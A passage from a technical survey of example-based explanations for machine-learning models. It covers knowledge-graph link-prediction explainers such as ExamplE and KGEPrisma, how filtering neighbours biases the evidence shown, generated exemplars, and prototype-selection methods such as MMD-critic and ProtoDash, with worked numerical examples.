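The middle part is zero for triples with the target's predicate, so these are more likely to be retrieved. Triples with other predicates can still enter the list. A filter therefore drops the predicate from each retrieved triple and keeps the pair of entities only if the graph links them by the target's predicate. In one case, TransE predicted that "bacteria family" is the broader category for the family Treponemataceae. The nearest example was the same statement about another family of bacteria, Bacillaceae, so the object matched exactly, unlike in the French and Russian examples for English.

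KGEPrisma also creates negative cases. For every surviving pair, it swaps the subject or the object for a random entity, checks that the graph does not contain the result, and then looks for patterns that separate the real pairs from the altered ones. These negatives are a poor substitute for nearby pairs with a different prediction, because a random swap may produce a pair that is easy to tell from a real one, such as a singer and a river. A swap may also produce a true fact that is missing from the graph.

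Wehner and colleagues increased the number of neighbours until further ones added little, and settled on 40. They warn that too many neighbours make the explanation less local and add noise. On a small graph of family relations, their method was roughly 50 to 200 times faster than Kelpie, an earlier method that tests the effect of altering the training facts.

### Filtering by label

When a model classifies images or medical records, every stored case is already a possible example. The usual filter, described earlier, keeps only the cases with the predicted label, so the examples agree with any prediction the model makes.

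The table lists the six nearest stored beats for each of two heartbeats that a network classified as normal. "Ventricular" marks an abnormal beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart.

| Neighbour | Beat A | Beat B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, normal | 0.20, ventricular |
| 2 | 0.25, normal | 0.22, normal |
| 3 | 0.30, normal | 0.24, ventricular |
| 4 | 0.35, normal | 0.27, ventricular |
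| 5 | 0.40, normal | 0.29, normal |
| 6 | 0.45, normal | 0.33, normal |

When the display shows only the three nearest "normal" beats, their distances are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 for A and 0.22, 0.29 and 0.33 for B, so the two predictions look equally well supported. Without the filter, the three nearest beats are all normal for A, but two of the three are ventricular for B, which would prompt a careful doctor to look again. If the network had classified B as ventricular instead, the same filter would have shown three ventricular beats at 0.20, 0.24 and 0.27, and that prediction would have looked just as well supported.

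*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested an interface without this filtering with 14 physicians. It showed the nearest heartbeats from all classes, with their labels and their similarity to the new beat. The physicians related disagreement among the neighbours to medical concepts, and could judge whether it came from a real ambiguity in the recording or from a model that had learned poorly. When they used a display that ranked important features instead, they often found reasons to accept wrong predictions. The study does not isolate the effect of the filter, because the interface also let physicians edit the heartbeat and watch the output change.

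Showing similar examples with different labels doesn't suit everyone. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a project on explanations for people without technical training, some participants used disagreement among similar examples to judge how far to trust the AI. Another participant, who was looking at similar birds with several different labels, felt there were too many choices.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared two filters in *PCNN*. Participants saw a photograph of a bird, the species that a classifier had predicted, and five training images, and had to say whether the prediction was right. For 33 people, all five images came from the predicted species, and for the other 27, one image came from each of the classifier's five most probable species.

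| | Predicted species only | Five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions that people rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct predictions that people accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

The overall figures are better with five species, but the researchers sampled equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, while the classifier was right 88.59% of the time. If people behaved the same way at that rate, they would judge about 83% of cases correctly with one species and 76% with five. Five species would be better only if the classifier were wrong more than about 29% of the time, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally serious. The threshold is lower when a missed error does much more harm than a needless check, as in medicine.

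Taking one neighbour from each of five classes also means that four of the five images always contradict the prediction, even when the hundred nearest training images all support it. This may be why people rejected more of the correct predictions.

A designer can instead keep the filter and report what it removed. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts the most common label among the 20 nearest training images. The classifier displays up to five of the images with this label, next to the label's share of the 20. If only two of the 20 have the predicted label, the user sees two images and a confidence of 10%. For heartbeat B above, the equivalent would be a note that three of the six nearest beats were normal.

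#### Which label counts

Neighbours can be filtered by the label recorded in the data or by the label the model gives them, and these can differ. Keeping only neighbours whose recorded label matches the model's prediction for the new input removes the ventricular beats from B's list. Filtering by the model's own labels may remove far fewer cases, because a model usually gives very close neighbours the same label. If the network had misclassified all three ventricular beats as normal, they would pass this second filter. Showing their recorded labels would then reveal that the network makes mistakes in this part of the latent space.

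In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants judged AI predictions of people's incomes or professions with the help of two examples. They tended to notice when the AI had been wrong on those examples, and the researchers counted these errors as a sign that the prediction was unreliable. A filter that keeps only correctly classified cases would remove this sign.

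A developer can filter neighbours by the new input's true label only when that label is already known, usually during debugging. A developer who knows that beat B is ventricular can compare the nearest ventricular beats with the nearest normal ones to investigate the error.

### Filtering by distance or number

With a distance threshold, or radius, of 0.30, beat A has three neighbours and beat B has five, three of which are ventricular. The number of neighbours is useful because an input with none inside the radius is unlike anything in the corpus. The radius is hard to choose because distances have no natural unit, so 0.30 may be close in one model and far in another. A radius that suits a crowded region may also return no neighbours in a sparse one.

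A search for a fixed number of examples can return some that are too far from the input, and filtering by label makes this worse. In the heartbeat data, only 0.8% of the beats belonged to the rarest class. If the model predicts that class, the three nearest beats with the same label may be much farther away than dozens of beats with other labels. Printing the distances or ranks beside the examples would show this.

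The number of neighbours can also bias the result if the software chooses it after seeing the labels. *Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) describes a system that identifies crystalline materials from X-ray patterns. It adds up the cosine similarities of the neighbours in each class, converts the sums to probabilities, tries several neighbourhood sizes, and keeps the size that gives the highest top probability. Suppose there are two classes and the system tries sizes two and five. The two nearest neighbours are in class X with similarities of 0.9, and the next three are in class Y with similarities of 0.8. With two neighbours the sums are 1.8 and 0, and a standard softmax (temperature 1) gives X a probability of 86%. With five neighbours the sums are 1.8 and 2.4, which gives Y 65%. The rule therefore picks two neighbours, both in X, and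 predicts X, leaving out the three that would have reversed the prediction. The system can also ignore neighbours with negative similarity, to keep out contradictory evidence.

The few highest-ranked cases may be a poor selection. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested ways of choosing 1, 5, 10 or 25 training documents to explain a language model's output. Most of their rankings used estimated influence rather than embedding distance. They scored each selection by how well a weighted average of its documents' gradients could rebuild the output's loss gradient. The score is the average squared length of the original gradient divided by the average squared error of the rebuilt one, so a score of 1 means that the selection did no better than a vector of zeros. The usual strategies, such as taking the highest-ranked documents, often scored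 below a random selection.

Taking only the highest-ranked documents is a problem because outliers rank highly for many outputs and the top documents often repeat one another. Repetition can also affect searches by distance, since the five nearest photographs of a cat may all come from one afternoon. Schoenegger and Roth instead select documents one at a time from the 100 highest-ranked, balancing each document's influence against how well it represents those that the selection does not yet cover. Their score measures gradients, and they did not test whether people learn more from the selections it favours.

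### Generating examples instead of retrieving them

Retrieval can return only examples that are already in the corpus. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) presents ABELE, a method that instead creates new images near the one being explained. ABELE only needs to be able to submit images to the classifier and read the labels it returns.

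ABELE gets its latent space from a separate network, an adversarial autoencoder, which has an encoder, a decoder and a discriminator. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and the decoder turns any set of such numbers back into an image. The discriminator estimates whether a set of numbers could plausibly have come from a real image. For handwritten digits, Guidotti and colleagues compressed each image's 784 pixels into four numbers.

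To explain why a classifier labelled a digit as a 9, ABELE encodes the image and generates many points around it in latent space. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, steers the sampling so that the classifier labels some of the decoded images as 9 and others differently. The discriminator rejects implausible points. The decoder turns the rest into images, and the classifier labels them.

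ABELE then trains a decision tree to predict these labels from the latent numbers. The original image's path through the tree gives a rule, for example "if the first number is above 0.3 and the third is below −0.5, the label is 9". The method also finds the rules for other labels that break the fewest of these conditions. It then generates new points that satisfy each rule and decodes them into exemplars, which have the original label, and counter-exemplars, which have another label.

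For the 9, the exemplars included digits that looked much like a 4 but still had a closed loop at the top. Among the counter-exemplars, one with a gap in the loop was labelled a 4, and one with a thinner lower part was labelled a 7. A filtered set of retrieved 9s would not show where the label changes. But the designer decides how many counter-exemplars to display, so showing two beside three exemplars doesn't mean that 40% of the neighbourhood has a different label.

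The labels on these images are accurate because the classifier assigned them to the images shown. However, the autoencoder learned its latent space from images without using the classifier, so two images can be close in that space and far apart in the classifier's hidden layers. ABELE's examples show what the classifier does with similar images, but they are not evidence that it represents those images similarly. The images are also synthetic, so they cannot be training cases that caused the prediction.

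ABELE's rules are also approximations. Guidotti and colleagues compared how well its decision tree and the simple model in LIME, a widely used explanation method, reproduced the classifier's labels on their generated neighbours. ABELE did better for random forests, while LIME was slightly ahead for neural networks, though its results varied more. The decoder also adds errors. On small colour photographs outside its training set, the typical error per pixel was about 45 on a scale from 0 to 255.

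Guidotti and colleagues evaluated the examples by using them as the training set of a nearest-neighbour classifier, not by testing them on people. They compared the results with those of two methods that select real images as prototypes. ABELE's images gave better accuracy with one to four examples, but one of the other methods did better with larger sets.

A method can use generated neighbours without showing them to the user. *LinkLogic* (Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of the same name for knowledge graphs. It makes 1,000 copies of the target triple and adds random noise to each copy's subject and object vectors. The copies can't be shown as examples because a noisy copy of Maria Mozart's vector, for instance, is not the vector of any real person. Instead, the software fits a regression to find which chains of nearby facts become more or less plausible along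 with the target, and shows those chains. For the prediction that Leopold Mozart was Maria's parent, a good chain would be that her parent Anna was married to Leopold.

LinkLogic took less than 10 seconds per triple. It returned an average of 1.9 chains for true facts and 0.2 for false ones, so an empty result was some evidence that a fact was false. But even for true facts, the regressions accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the model's scores.

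## What changes when examples are merged strictly or permissively?

After filtering, ExamplE may have a dozen triples that resemble the target, and a reader would have to work out what they have in common. The method's third step merges them into a prototype graph, which describes the kinds of facts that surround such triples, and the fourth step combines the prototype and the examples in one picture. *Explaining Link Predictions in Knowledge Graph Embedding Models with Influential Examples* gives two merging rules, strict and permissive, which can produce very different prototypes from the same examples.

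### From examples to a prototype

The software first lists the predicates around each example, grouped by hop, which is the number of steps from the example's subject or object. In the example (drug A, treats, bronchitis), if drug A binds to a protein, "binds to" is listed at hop one. If that protein is part of a pathway, "part of" is listed at hop two. The software lists the predicates around the target triple in the same way. The lists contain no entities, so two drugs that bind to different proteins still share "binds to".

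Let *P*_h(*x*) be the set of predicates at hop *h* around a triple *x*, let *t* be the target, and let *e*₁ to *e*_n be the examples. The rules are then:

- Strict: *P*_h(*t*) ∩ *P*_h(*e*₁) ∩ … ∩ *P*_h(*e*_n)
- Permissive: *P*_h(*t*) ∩ (*P*_h(*e*₁) ∪ … ∪ *P*_h(*e*_n))

The strict rule keeps a predicate only if the target and every example have it. The permissive rule requires the target and at least one example to have it, and attaches a count of the examples that do.

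Suppose a model predicts (drug X, treats, asthma), and the two examples are (drug A, treats, bronchitis) and (drug B, treats, hay fever). The table shows an invented graph around them, with the permissive counts in brackets.

| Predicate | Hop | Target | Drug A | Drug B | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| binds to | 1 | yes | yes | yes | keeps | keeps (2) |
| affects | 1 | yes | yes | yes | keeps | keeps (2) |
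| has side effect | 1 | yes | yes | no | drops | keeps (1) |
| interacts with | 1 | yes | no | yes | drops | keeps (1) |
| approved in | 1 | no | yes | yes | drops | drops |
| part of | 2 | yes | yes | no | drops | keeps (1) |
| expressed in | 2 | yes | no | yes | drops | keeps (1) |

The strict prototype has two predicates. The drug binds to something and the disease affects something, which is true of almost any treatment. The permissive prototype is more detailed, with six predicates, but each example has only four of them. A reader could easily suppose that some known treatment has all six, when none does.

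Both rules keep only predicates that the target has, so they drop "approved in", which the two examples share but the target lacks. If drug X has no approval anywhere, that may be a good reason to doubt the prediction, but neither prototype can show it.

The last step builds the explanation graph from three inputs, which the European Patent Office record lists as the prototype graph, the example triples and the target triple. The graph has two layers, a prototype plane for the merged pattern and an examples plane for the individual cases. The examples plane matters more under the permissive rule, because a reader can use it to check whether a given example fits the pattern.

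### Adding more examples

Adding examples can only shrink a strict prototype and only enlarge a permissive one. Suppose the search also returns (drug C, treats, insomnia), and the graph records only a side effect and an approval for drug C. The strict prototype becomes empty because drug C lacks both "binds to" and "affects". The permissive prototype keeps its six predicates, and the count for "has side effect" rises to two.

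Drug C must bind to something, and insomnia must affect something, so the strict prototype is empty only because the graph is incomplete. Under the strict rule, one missing record has the same effect as a real difference between the drugs.

The strict and permissive rules diverge as the number of examples grows. Suppose the target has a predicate, and each example independently has it with probability *p*. With *n* examples, the strict rule keeps the predicate with probability *p*ⁿ, and the permissive rule keeps it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares a common predicate (*p* = 0.8) with an incidental one (*p* = 0.2). Its last two rows show a compromise that keeps predicates found in at least 60% of the examples.

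| Rule | Predicate | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | common | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Strict | incidental | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Permissive | common | 0.9997 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| Permissive | incidental | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| At least 60% | common | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| At least 60% | incidental | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

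A strict prototype built from many examples is likely to be empty or trivial. If the target has ten common, independent predicates, the prototype is empty 2% of the time with five examples, 32% with ten and 89% with twenty. The predicates that remain tend to be those that nearly everything has. With twenty examples, a predicate with a probability of 0.99 remains 82% of the time, compared with 1% for each common one.

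The permissive rule, by contrast, keeps nearly every incidental predicate when it merges twenty examples, so the prototype becomes little more than a list of what the graph records about the target. The prototype also may not match any example. With five examples and ten common predicates, it almost always contains all ten, but there is a 57% chance that no example has all ten.

The search picks examples that resemble the target, so they usually resemble one another too. This makes them more likely to share predicates than the calculation assumes, because it treats them as independent. But each additional example is also farther from the target, which probably makes it less likely to share the target's predicates. Each change will go in the same direction on every graph, though the exact figures will vary.

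### A threshold between the two rules

The 60% rule in the table is one case of a general rule that keeps a predicate if at least *k* of the *n* examples have it. Setting *k* to *n* gives the strict rule, and setting it to 1 gives the permissive one. This generalisation is not in the paper by Janik and Costabello, which defines only the two extremes. The probability of keeping a predicate is

Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(*n*, *j*) *p*^j (1 − *p*)^{n−j}

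where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* examples out of *n*.

Such a threshold can be applied to the permissive output without rerunning the method, because the counts are already there. In the graph with drugs A and B, keeping only predicates with a count of two gives the strict prototype. The permissive output therefore contains everything in the strict one and more, provided that the display includes the counts. Without them, a reader can't tell that both examples have "binds to" but only one has "expressed in".

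No threshold solves the problem of trivial predicates. "Binds to" has the highest possible count in the example, but if nearly every drug in the graph has it, that count doesn't help explain why drug X should treat asthma. We would also need to know how often the predicate occurs around drugs that do not treat such diseases.

### What the experiments tested

Janik and Costabello did not compare strict and permissive merging. Their experiments removed the retrieved examples from the training data and measured how much the model's performance fell, and they treated the explanation graph as an "extra add-on". Merging happens after retrieval, so the choice of rule does not affect which triples the experiment removes. The results would be the same even if every prototype were empty, so they are evidence only about the examples.

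Another reason good examples can produce a poor prototype is that the embedding model determines only which examples the search finds. The software reads the predicates around those examples from the graph. A prototype therefore describes what the graph records near similar cases, and the model may have relied on only some of that information, or none.

Comparing the rules would probably require writing new code. Janik and Costabello planned to release their code in the AmpliGraph library, but the library's *Changelog* (2024) lists no explanation module up to version 2.1.0. It does record a nearest-neighbour search, added in May 2021. Janik's conference talk *Explaining Link Predictions in Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (2026) still includes ExamplE, comparing it with Kelpie and two other methods on speed, memory use and whether their explanations make sense to users.

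### KGEPrisma: learning which patterns matter

KGEPrisma also starts from neighbours in latent space, but it looks for patterns that distinguish them from altered cases, instead of counting what they have in common. Wehner and colleagues divide the method into five steps, beginning with the retrieval and filtering described earlier:

1. Retrieve the nearest training triples.
2. Form real and altered entity pairs from them.
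3. Follow paths through the graph around each pair and turn them into general patterns, called clauses.
4. Train a small model to tell the real pairs from the altered ones by their clauses, and rank the clauses by how much they help.
5. Fill in the best clauses with actual entities and show the result.

For step 3, suppose the target is (Alice, knows, Bob). One path might be that Alice knows Tom and Tom works with Bob. The software replaces Alice and Bob with the markers "Head" and "Tail" and replaces Tom with his class, which gives the clause

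knows(Head, Person) ∧ works_with(Person, Tail)

The clause keeps the order of the links and the type of entity in the middle, both of which ExamplE's lists of predicates omit. The software also records each clause's frequency, which is its share of all the clauses around that pair.

Wehner and colleagues do not simply pick the most frequent clauses, because a clause can be frequent without helping to distinguish real pairs from altered ones. The same objection applies to permissive counts. In step 4, a clause ranks highly only if it helps to separate the two groups. Pairs closer to the target count for more, with a weight of exp(−*d*²/σ²), where *d* is the distance to the target and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Wehner and colleagues tried three versions of the small model: an ensemble of decision trees, a linear regression called K-Lasso, and HSIC-Lasso, which can also detect non-linear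 relationships.

Because the swaps are random, even a generic predicate can rank highly. For example, "binds to" separates a drug from a river very well, although it applies to nearly every drug. Swapping the drug for another drug would be a harder and more useful test.

The small model also learns from labels taken from the graph, regardless of the score the embedding model gives each pair. Wehner and colleagues compare this step to LIME, but LIME trains its simple model on the outputs of the model it explains. In KGEPrisma, the embedding model affects only the choice of neighbours and their weights. If the embedding model has learned something that the graph's facts do not support, step 4 cannot directly detect it.

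#### Three forms of the same clause

Step 5 can present a clause in three ways. If Carol and Dave are the nearest pair who know each other, the forms are:

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Rule | If Alice knows a person who works with Bob, then Alice knows Bob |
| Instance | Alice knows Tom, and Tom works with Bob |
| Analogy | Carol knows Anja, Anja works with Dave, and Carol knows Dave |

The analogy is the closest to an ordinary explanation by similar example, but it also states why the target and the example are similar. For the bacteria family Treponemataceae, the instance is a chain of three facts: the family belongs to the order Spirochaetales, the order belongs to the division Eubacteria, and the division also contains the category "bacteria family". The analogy gives a chain of the same form for Bacillaceae, through a different order. The target and the example both fit the whole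 pattern, which a permissive prototype does not guarantee.

#### Results

To test faithfulness, Wehner and colleagues selected 30 predictions that the model had ranked first, deleted the triples in their explanations from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. They then measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by each prediction's new rank. An MRR of 1 means every prediction still ranks first, so a lower MRR suggests the explanations contained facts the model needed.

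The experiments used three embedding models on three graphs: FB15k-237, WN18RR (relations between word meanings) and Kinship (family relations). The table gives average MRRs over ten runs. AnyBURL Explainer is a rival method that learns logical rules from the graph without using the embedding model. The KGEPrisma column shows the HSIC-Lasso version throughout.

| Graph and model | Nothing removed | Random nearby path | AnyBURL Explainer | Kelpie | KGEPrisma |
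|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Kinship, TransE | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
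| Kinship, DistMult | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Kinship, ConvE | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

KGEPrisma has the lowest figure in four of the nine rows and ties for the lowest in two more. The first column is below 1 because retraining moves some predictions out of first place even when nothing is missing.

No method worked for TransE on FB15k-237. Most of the predictions linked an entity to itself, such as Kansas City to Kansas City. Wehner and colleagues conclude that the model memorises such facts, but TransE's formula suggests another explanation. When the subject and the object are the same, their vectors cancel and the score is −‖*e*_p‖, which depends only on the predicate. Once the model has learned a vector near zero for that predicate, it will rank the self-link first for almost any entity. Deleting facts about Kansas City would then make little difference.

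On Kinship, TransE relied mostly on inverse relations, such as inferring that Hans is Tom's brother from the fact that Tom is Hans's. Kelpie found these, and removing them reduced the MRR to 0.05. KGEPrisma missed them more often, and removing what it returned left the MRR at 0.58. Wehner and colleagues observe that the patterns KGEPrisma returned were sensible justifications, although less faithful to the model. A reader who saw only these explanations could not have told that they were less faithful.

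The same caution applies to an example that favours KGEPrisma. DistMult predicted that an actor's net worth is measured in US dollars. KGEPrisma's explanation was three films the actor had appeared in, all with budgets in dollars, while AnyBURL Explainer's was an award nomination shared with another actor. Wehner and colleagues call the first explanation sensible and the second irrelevant. They are judging plausibility, so evidence of faithfulness has to come from the removal test.

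### Length and effectiveness

The removal test favours long explanations, since deleting more facts usually does more damage. The explanation with the three films contains at least six facts (one role and one budget for each film), and the Treponemataceae chain contains three. The results tables for KGEPrisma do not show how many facts each method removed. An MRR of 0.00 after rounding means the predictions typically fell below about 200th place. The explanations may have contained exactly the facts that mattered, or removing them may have left the model with too few facts about the entities to predict anything.

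Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, propose to judge explanations on length and effectiveness together. One of them, Tarek Besold, also worked on KGEPrisma. For a set of triples *X*, the length |*X*| is the number of triples and should be small. The effectiveness Ψ should be large. In their main definition, it is the number of places the prediction falls after someone removes *X* and retrains the model:

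Ψ = *R*_after − *R*_before

One explanation is better than another only if it is at least as short and at least as effective, and strictly better on one of these measures. Suppose a prediction ranks first. Removing one triple drops it to 16th place, an effect of 15, and removing a different set of two drops it to 31st, an effect of 30. Neither explanation is better overall, because the first is shorter and the second is more effective. The explanations that no other explanation beats form a Pareto front.

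Lonardi and colleagues tried this on FB15k-237 with the embedding model ComplEx and 50 predictions it ranked first. They ran Kelpie twice, once with up to four triples per explanation and once with only one. Data Poisoning and CRIAGE each estimate which single triple the prediction depends on most, without retraining the model for every candidate.

| Method | Mean length | Mean fall in rank | MRR | Predictions still first |
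|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 80% |
| Kelpie, one triple | 1 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 78% |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 96% |

Kelpie's explanations are easily the most effective, with about twice the effect of Data Poisoning's, but they are almost four times as long, so both methods are on the Pareto front. With one triple, Kelpie is slightly behind Data Poisoning on the mean fall in rank, so most of its lead comes from using more triples.

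All the effects are small, and at least 72% of the predictions still ranked first under every method. Wehner and colleagues reported an MRR of 0.37 for Kelpie on the same graph with DistMult, compared with 0.82 here with ComplEx. The experiments also used different predictions and settings, so figures from one study are a poor guide to those from another.

The choice of measure can also change the order of the methods. Lonardi and colleagues imagine two predictions that both rank second. One method moves both to third, while another leaves one in second place and moves the other to fourth. The total fall is two places for each method, but the MRR is 0.33 for the first and 0.38 for the second, because MRR gives more weight to changes near the top. They suggest also reporting the mean fall in rank, although a single prediction can distort it. CRIAGE's mean fall of 0.14 is a total of seven places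 across 50 predictions, most of them from one prediction.

This framework allows the comparison that the ExamplE experiments left out. For each prototype, one could delete the target's own facts that match its predicates, retrain the model, and record the number of deleted facts and the fall in rank. The strict prototype is always a subset of the permissive one, so it never requires more deletions. The permissive prototype would usually cause the larger fall because more facts are deleted. Lowering the threshold *k* from *n* to 1 would produce a series of prototypes between the two, and deleting the same number of random facts about the target would show how much of each fall comes from the number of deletions alone.

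## How are prototypes chosen to stand for a whole data set?

ExamplE and KGEPrisma search for a new pattern for every prediction. If a fixed set of 100 prototypes stands for the whole corpus instead, finding the nearest one takes 100 comparisons, however large the corpus is. People can also look through all 100 before anyone uses the system, which they can't do with a million training images. But the nearest prototype is usually farther from the input than the nearest of a million stored cases, so it is weaker evidence of how the model treats that input.

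Poché and colleagues observe that most methods select prototypes without using the model. The usual selection rules need only the distances or similarities between cases, so the prototypes reflect the model only if those values are computed from something the model produces, such as its embeddings.

### Choosing by distance

Suppose the corpus has six cat photographs and, for simplicity, each embedding is a single number. Photograph A is at 0, B at 1, C at 2, D at 6, E at 7 and F at 10. The corpus also has one dog photograph, at 8.

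The rule called *k*-medoids chooses the *k* real cases that minimise the total distance from every case to its nearest prototype:

*f*(*P*) = Σ_i min_{p ∈ P} *d*(*x*_i, *p*)

For the cats, with *k* = 2, the best choice is B and E. The six distances are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 3, which add up to 6. Replacing E with D would raise the total to 7. Checking every possible set takes too long on a large corpus, so software usually adds prototypes one at a time, choosing the case that lowers the total most.

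This rule ignores other classes, so it picks E although the dog is right beside it. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, take the other classes into account by treating the choice as a set cover problem. They draw a ball of radius ε around each candidate and minimise the sum of three quantities:

- the number of cases that no prototype of their own class covers
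- the number of times a prototype covers a case from another class
- the number of prototypes, multiplied by a small cost λ

Their preferred algorithm repeatedly adds the candidate with the largest gain. A candidate's gain is the number of newly covered cases of its class, minus the number of cases from other classes in its ball, minus λ. The algorithm stops when no candidate has a positive gain. They usually set λ to 1 divided by the number of cases, which is 1/7 here.

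With a radius of 1.5, B comes first because it covers A, B and C, for a gain of 3 − λ. D comes next because it covers D and E, for a gain of 2 − λ. E would cover the same two cats but also the dog, so its gain is only 1 − λ. F then joins the set, although it covers only itself. The dog gets no prototype, because a ball around it would cover one dog and one cat.

Bien and Tibshirani tried this on 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes. The first prototype, a 1, covered 986 of the 1,005 ones and four other digits. The set that classified test digits most accurately contained only 7 ones but 661 of the 731 twos, because people's handwritten twos vary much more than their ones. With *k*-medoids, the user has to decide how many prototypes each class gets.

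However, that set is too large to work as a summary. It has 3,372 prototypes, and all those after the first 458 cover only themselves. Setting λ above 1 would prevent such additions but reduce accuracy somewhat. The set's test error was 2.49%, compared with 3.09% when every training image was a possible neighbour. Bien and Tibshirani warn that the lower figure is optimistic because it is the best result picked on the test data.

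### Matching the whole distribution

MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, introduced, selects prototypes that are spread out in the same way as the data. It uses a kernel, a function *k* that scores the similarity of two cases. In the cat example, let *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−(*a* − *b*)²/2), which is 1 for identical embeddings, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. For *n* cases *x* and *m* prototypes *z*, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

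MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*x*_i, *x*_j) − (2/*nm*) Σ *k*(*x*_i, *z*_j) + (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*z*_i, *z*_j)

The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes. The middle term lowers MMD² when prototypes resemble many cases, and the last term raises it when prototypes resemble each other. At each step, the algorithm adds the case that gives the lowest MMD².

Of the six cats, B is the first prototype, with an MMD² of 0.54. A has a higher average similarity to the data than E (0.29 against 0.27), but it is so similar to B that adding it lowers MMD² only to 0.42. Adding E instead lowers MMD² to 0.14, so the prototypes are B and E.

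Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone rarely convey how varied a data set is, so MMD-critic also shows criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. To find them it uses the witness function, the average similarity of a case to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*, *x*_i) − (1/*m*) Σ *k*(*x*, *z*_j)

The criticisms are the cases where *f* is farthest from zero, chosen with an extra term that favours criticisms unlike one another. For F, *f* is 0.16, while for A, C and D it is between −0.04 and 0, so F is the criticism. A negative value means there are too many prototypes nearby, so a fairly ordinary case can also be a criticism. In a network's embeddings of photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

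Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the results of a pilot study from *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* in slides with the same title as the paper. Four people had to assign a new animal picture to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of random images and 56% with all the images. Adding criticisms also increased the time per question from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes. With only four people, the gap between 75% and 87.5% could easily be chance. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers wrote in a published review that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much.

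Adding prototypes one at a time may not give the best set. A standard theorem guarantees that this method reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the best possible value of an objective if extra prototypes never lower the objective and bring diminishing returns. Jitkrittum's slides give the conditions under which this holds for MMD-critic. One is that the similarity between any two different cases must be at most 1/(*n*³ + 2*n*² − 2*n* − 3) of a case's similarity to itself. For six cases the limit is 1/273, far below the 0.61 between A and B, and for 1,000 cases it is about one billionth. The guarantee therefore covers only data in which different cases have almost no similarity under the kernel, where prototypes would be of little use. The algorithm may still do well on other data, but without this guarantee.

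#### Prototypes with weights

MMD-critic counts all its prototypes equally. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each one a weight *w*_j of zero or more and maximise

*l*(*w*) = Σ *w*_j μ_j − ½ Σ *w*_i *w*_j *k*(*z*_i, *z*_j)

where μ_j is the average similarity of candidate *j* to the data. ProtoDash adds the candidate with the largest gradient, μ_j − Σ *w*_i *k*(*z*_i, *z*_j), which is its similarity to the data minus the part that the existing prototypes already account for. It then recalculates all the weights.

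B again comes first, with a weight of 0.37. Choosing B reduces A's gradient from 0.29 to 0.07 but leaves E's at 0.27, so E is next, with a weight of 0.27. B has the larger weight because it has two close neighbours and E has one. F would follow, with a weight of 0.17. Gurumoorthy and colleagues treat the examples with the smallest weights as criticisms, so the same procedure can supply both prototypes and criticisms.

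ProtoDash works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, but its guarantee is weaker than 63% and depends on the data. It can also choose prototypes from one data set to represent another, such as training images to represent the pictures users upload. *SPOT a framework for selection of prototypes using optimal transport* presents another weighted method, which replaces MMD with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to move the prototypes' weight to match the data. The 63% guarantee holds for this objective.

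### Averages and real cases

The table compares the choices with those of *k*-means, a common clustering method whose prototypes are averages.

| Rule | Prototypes for the six cats |
|---|---|
| *k*-means, two clusters | 1 and 7.67 |
| *k*-medoids, two prototypes | B (1) and E (7) |
| Set cover, radius 1.5 | B (1), D (6) and F (10) |
| MMD-critic, two prototypes | B (1) and E (7), with F (10) as a criticism |
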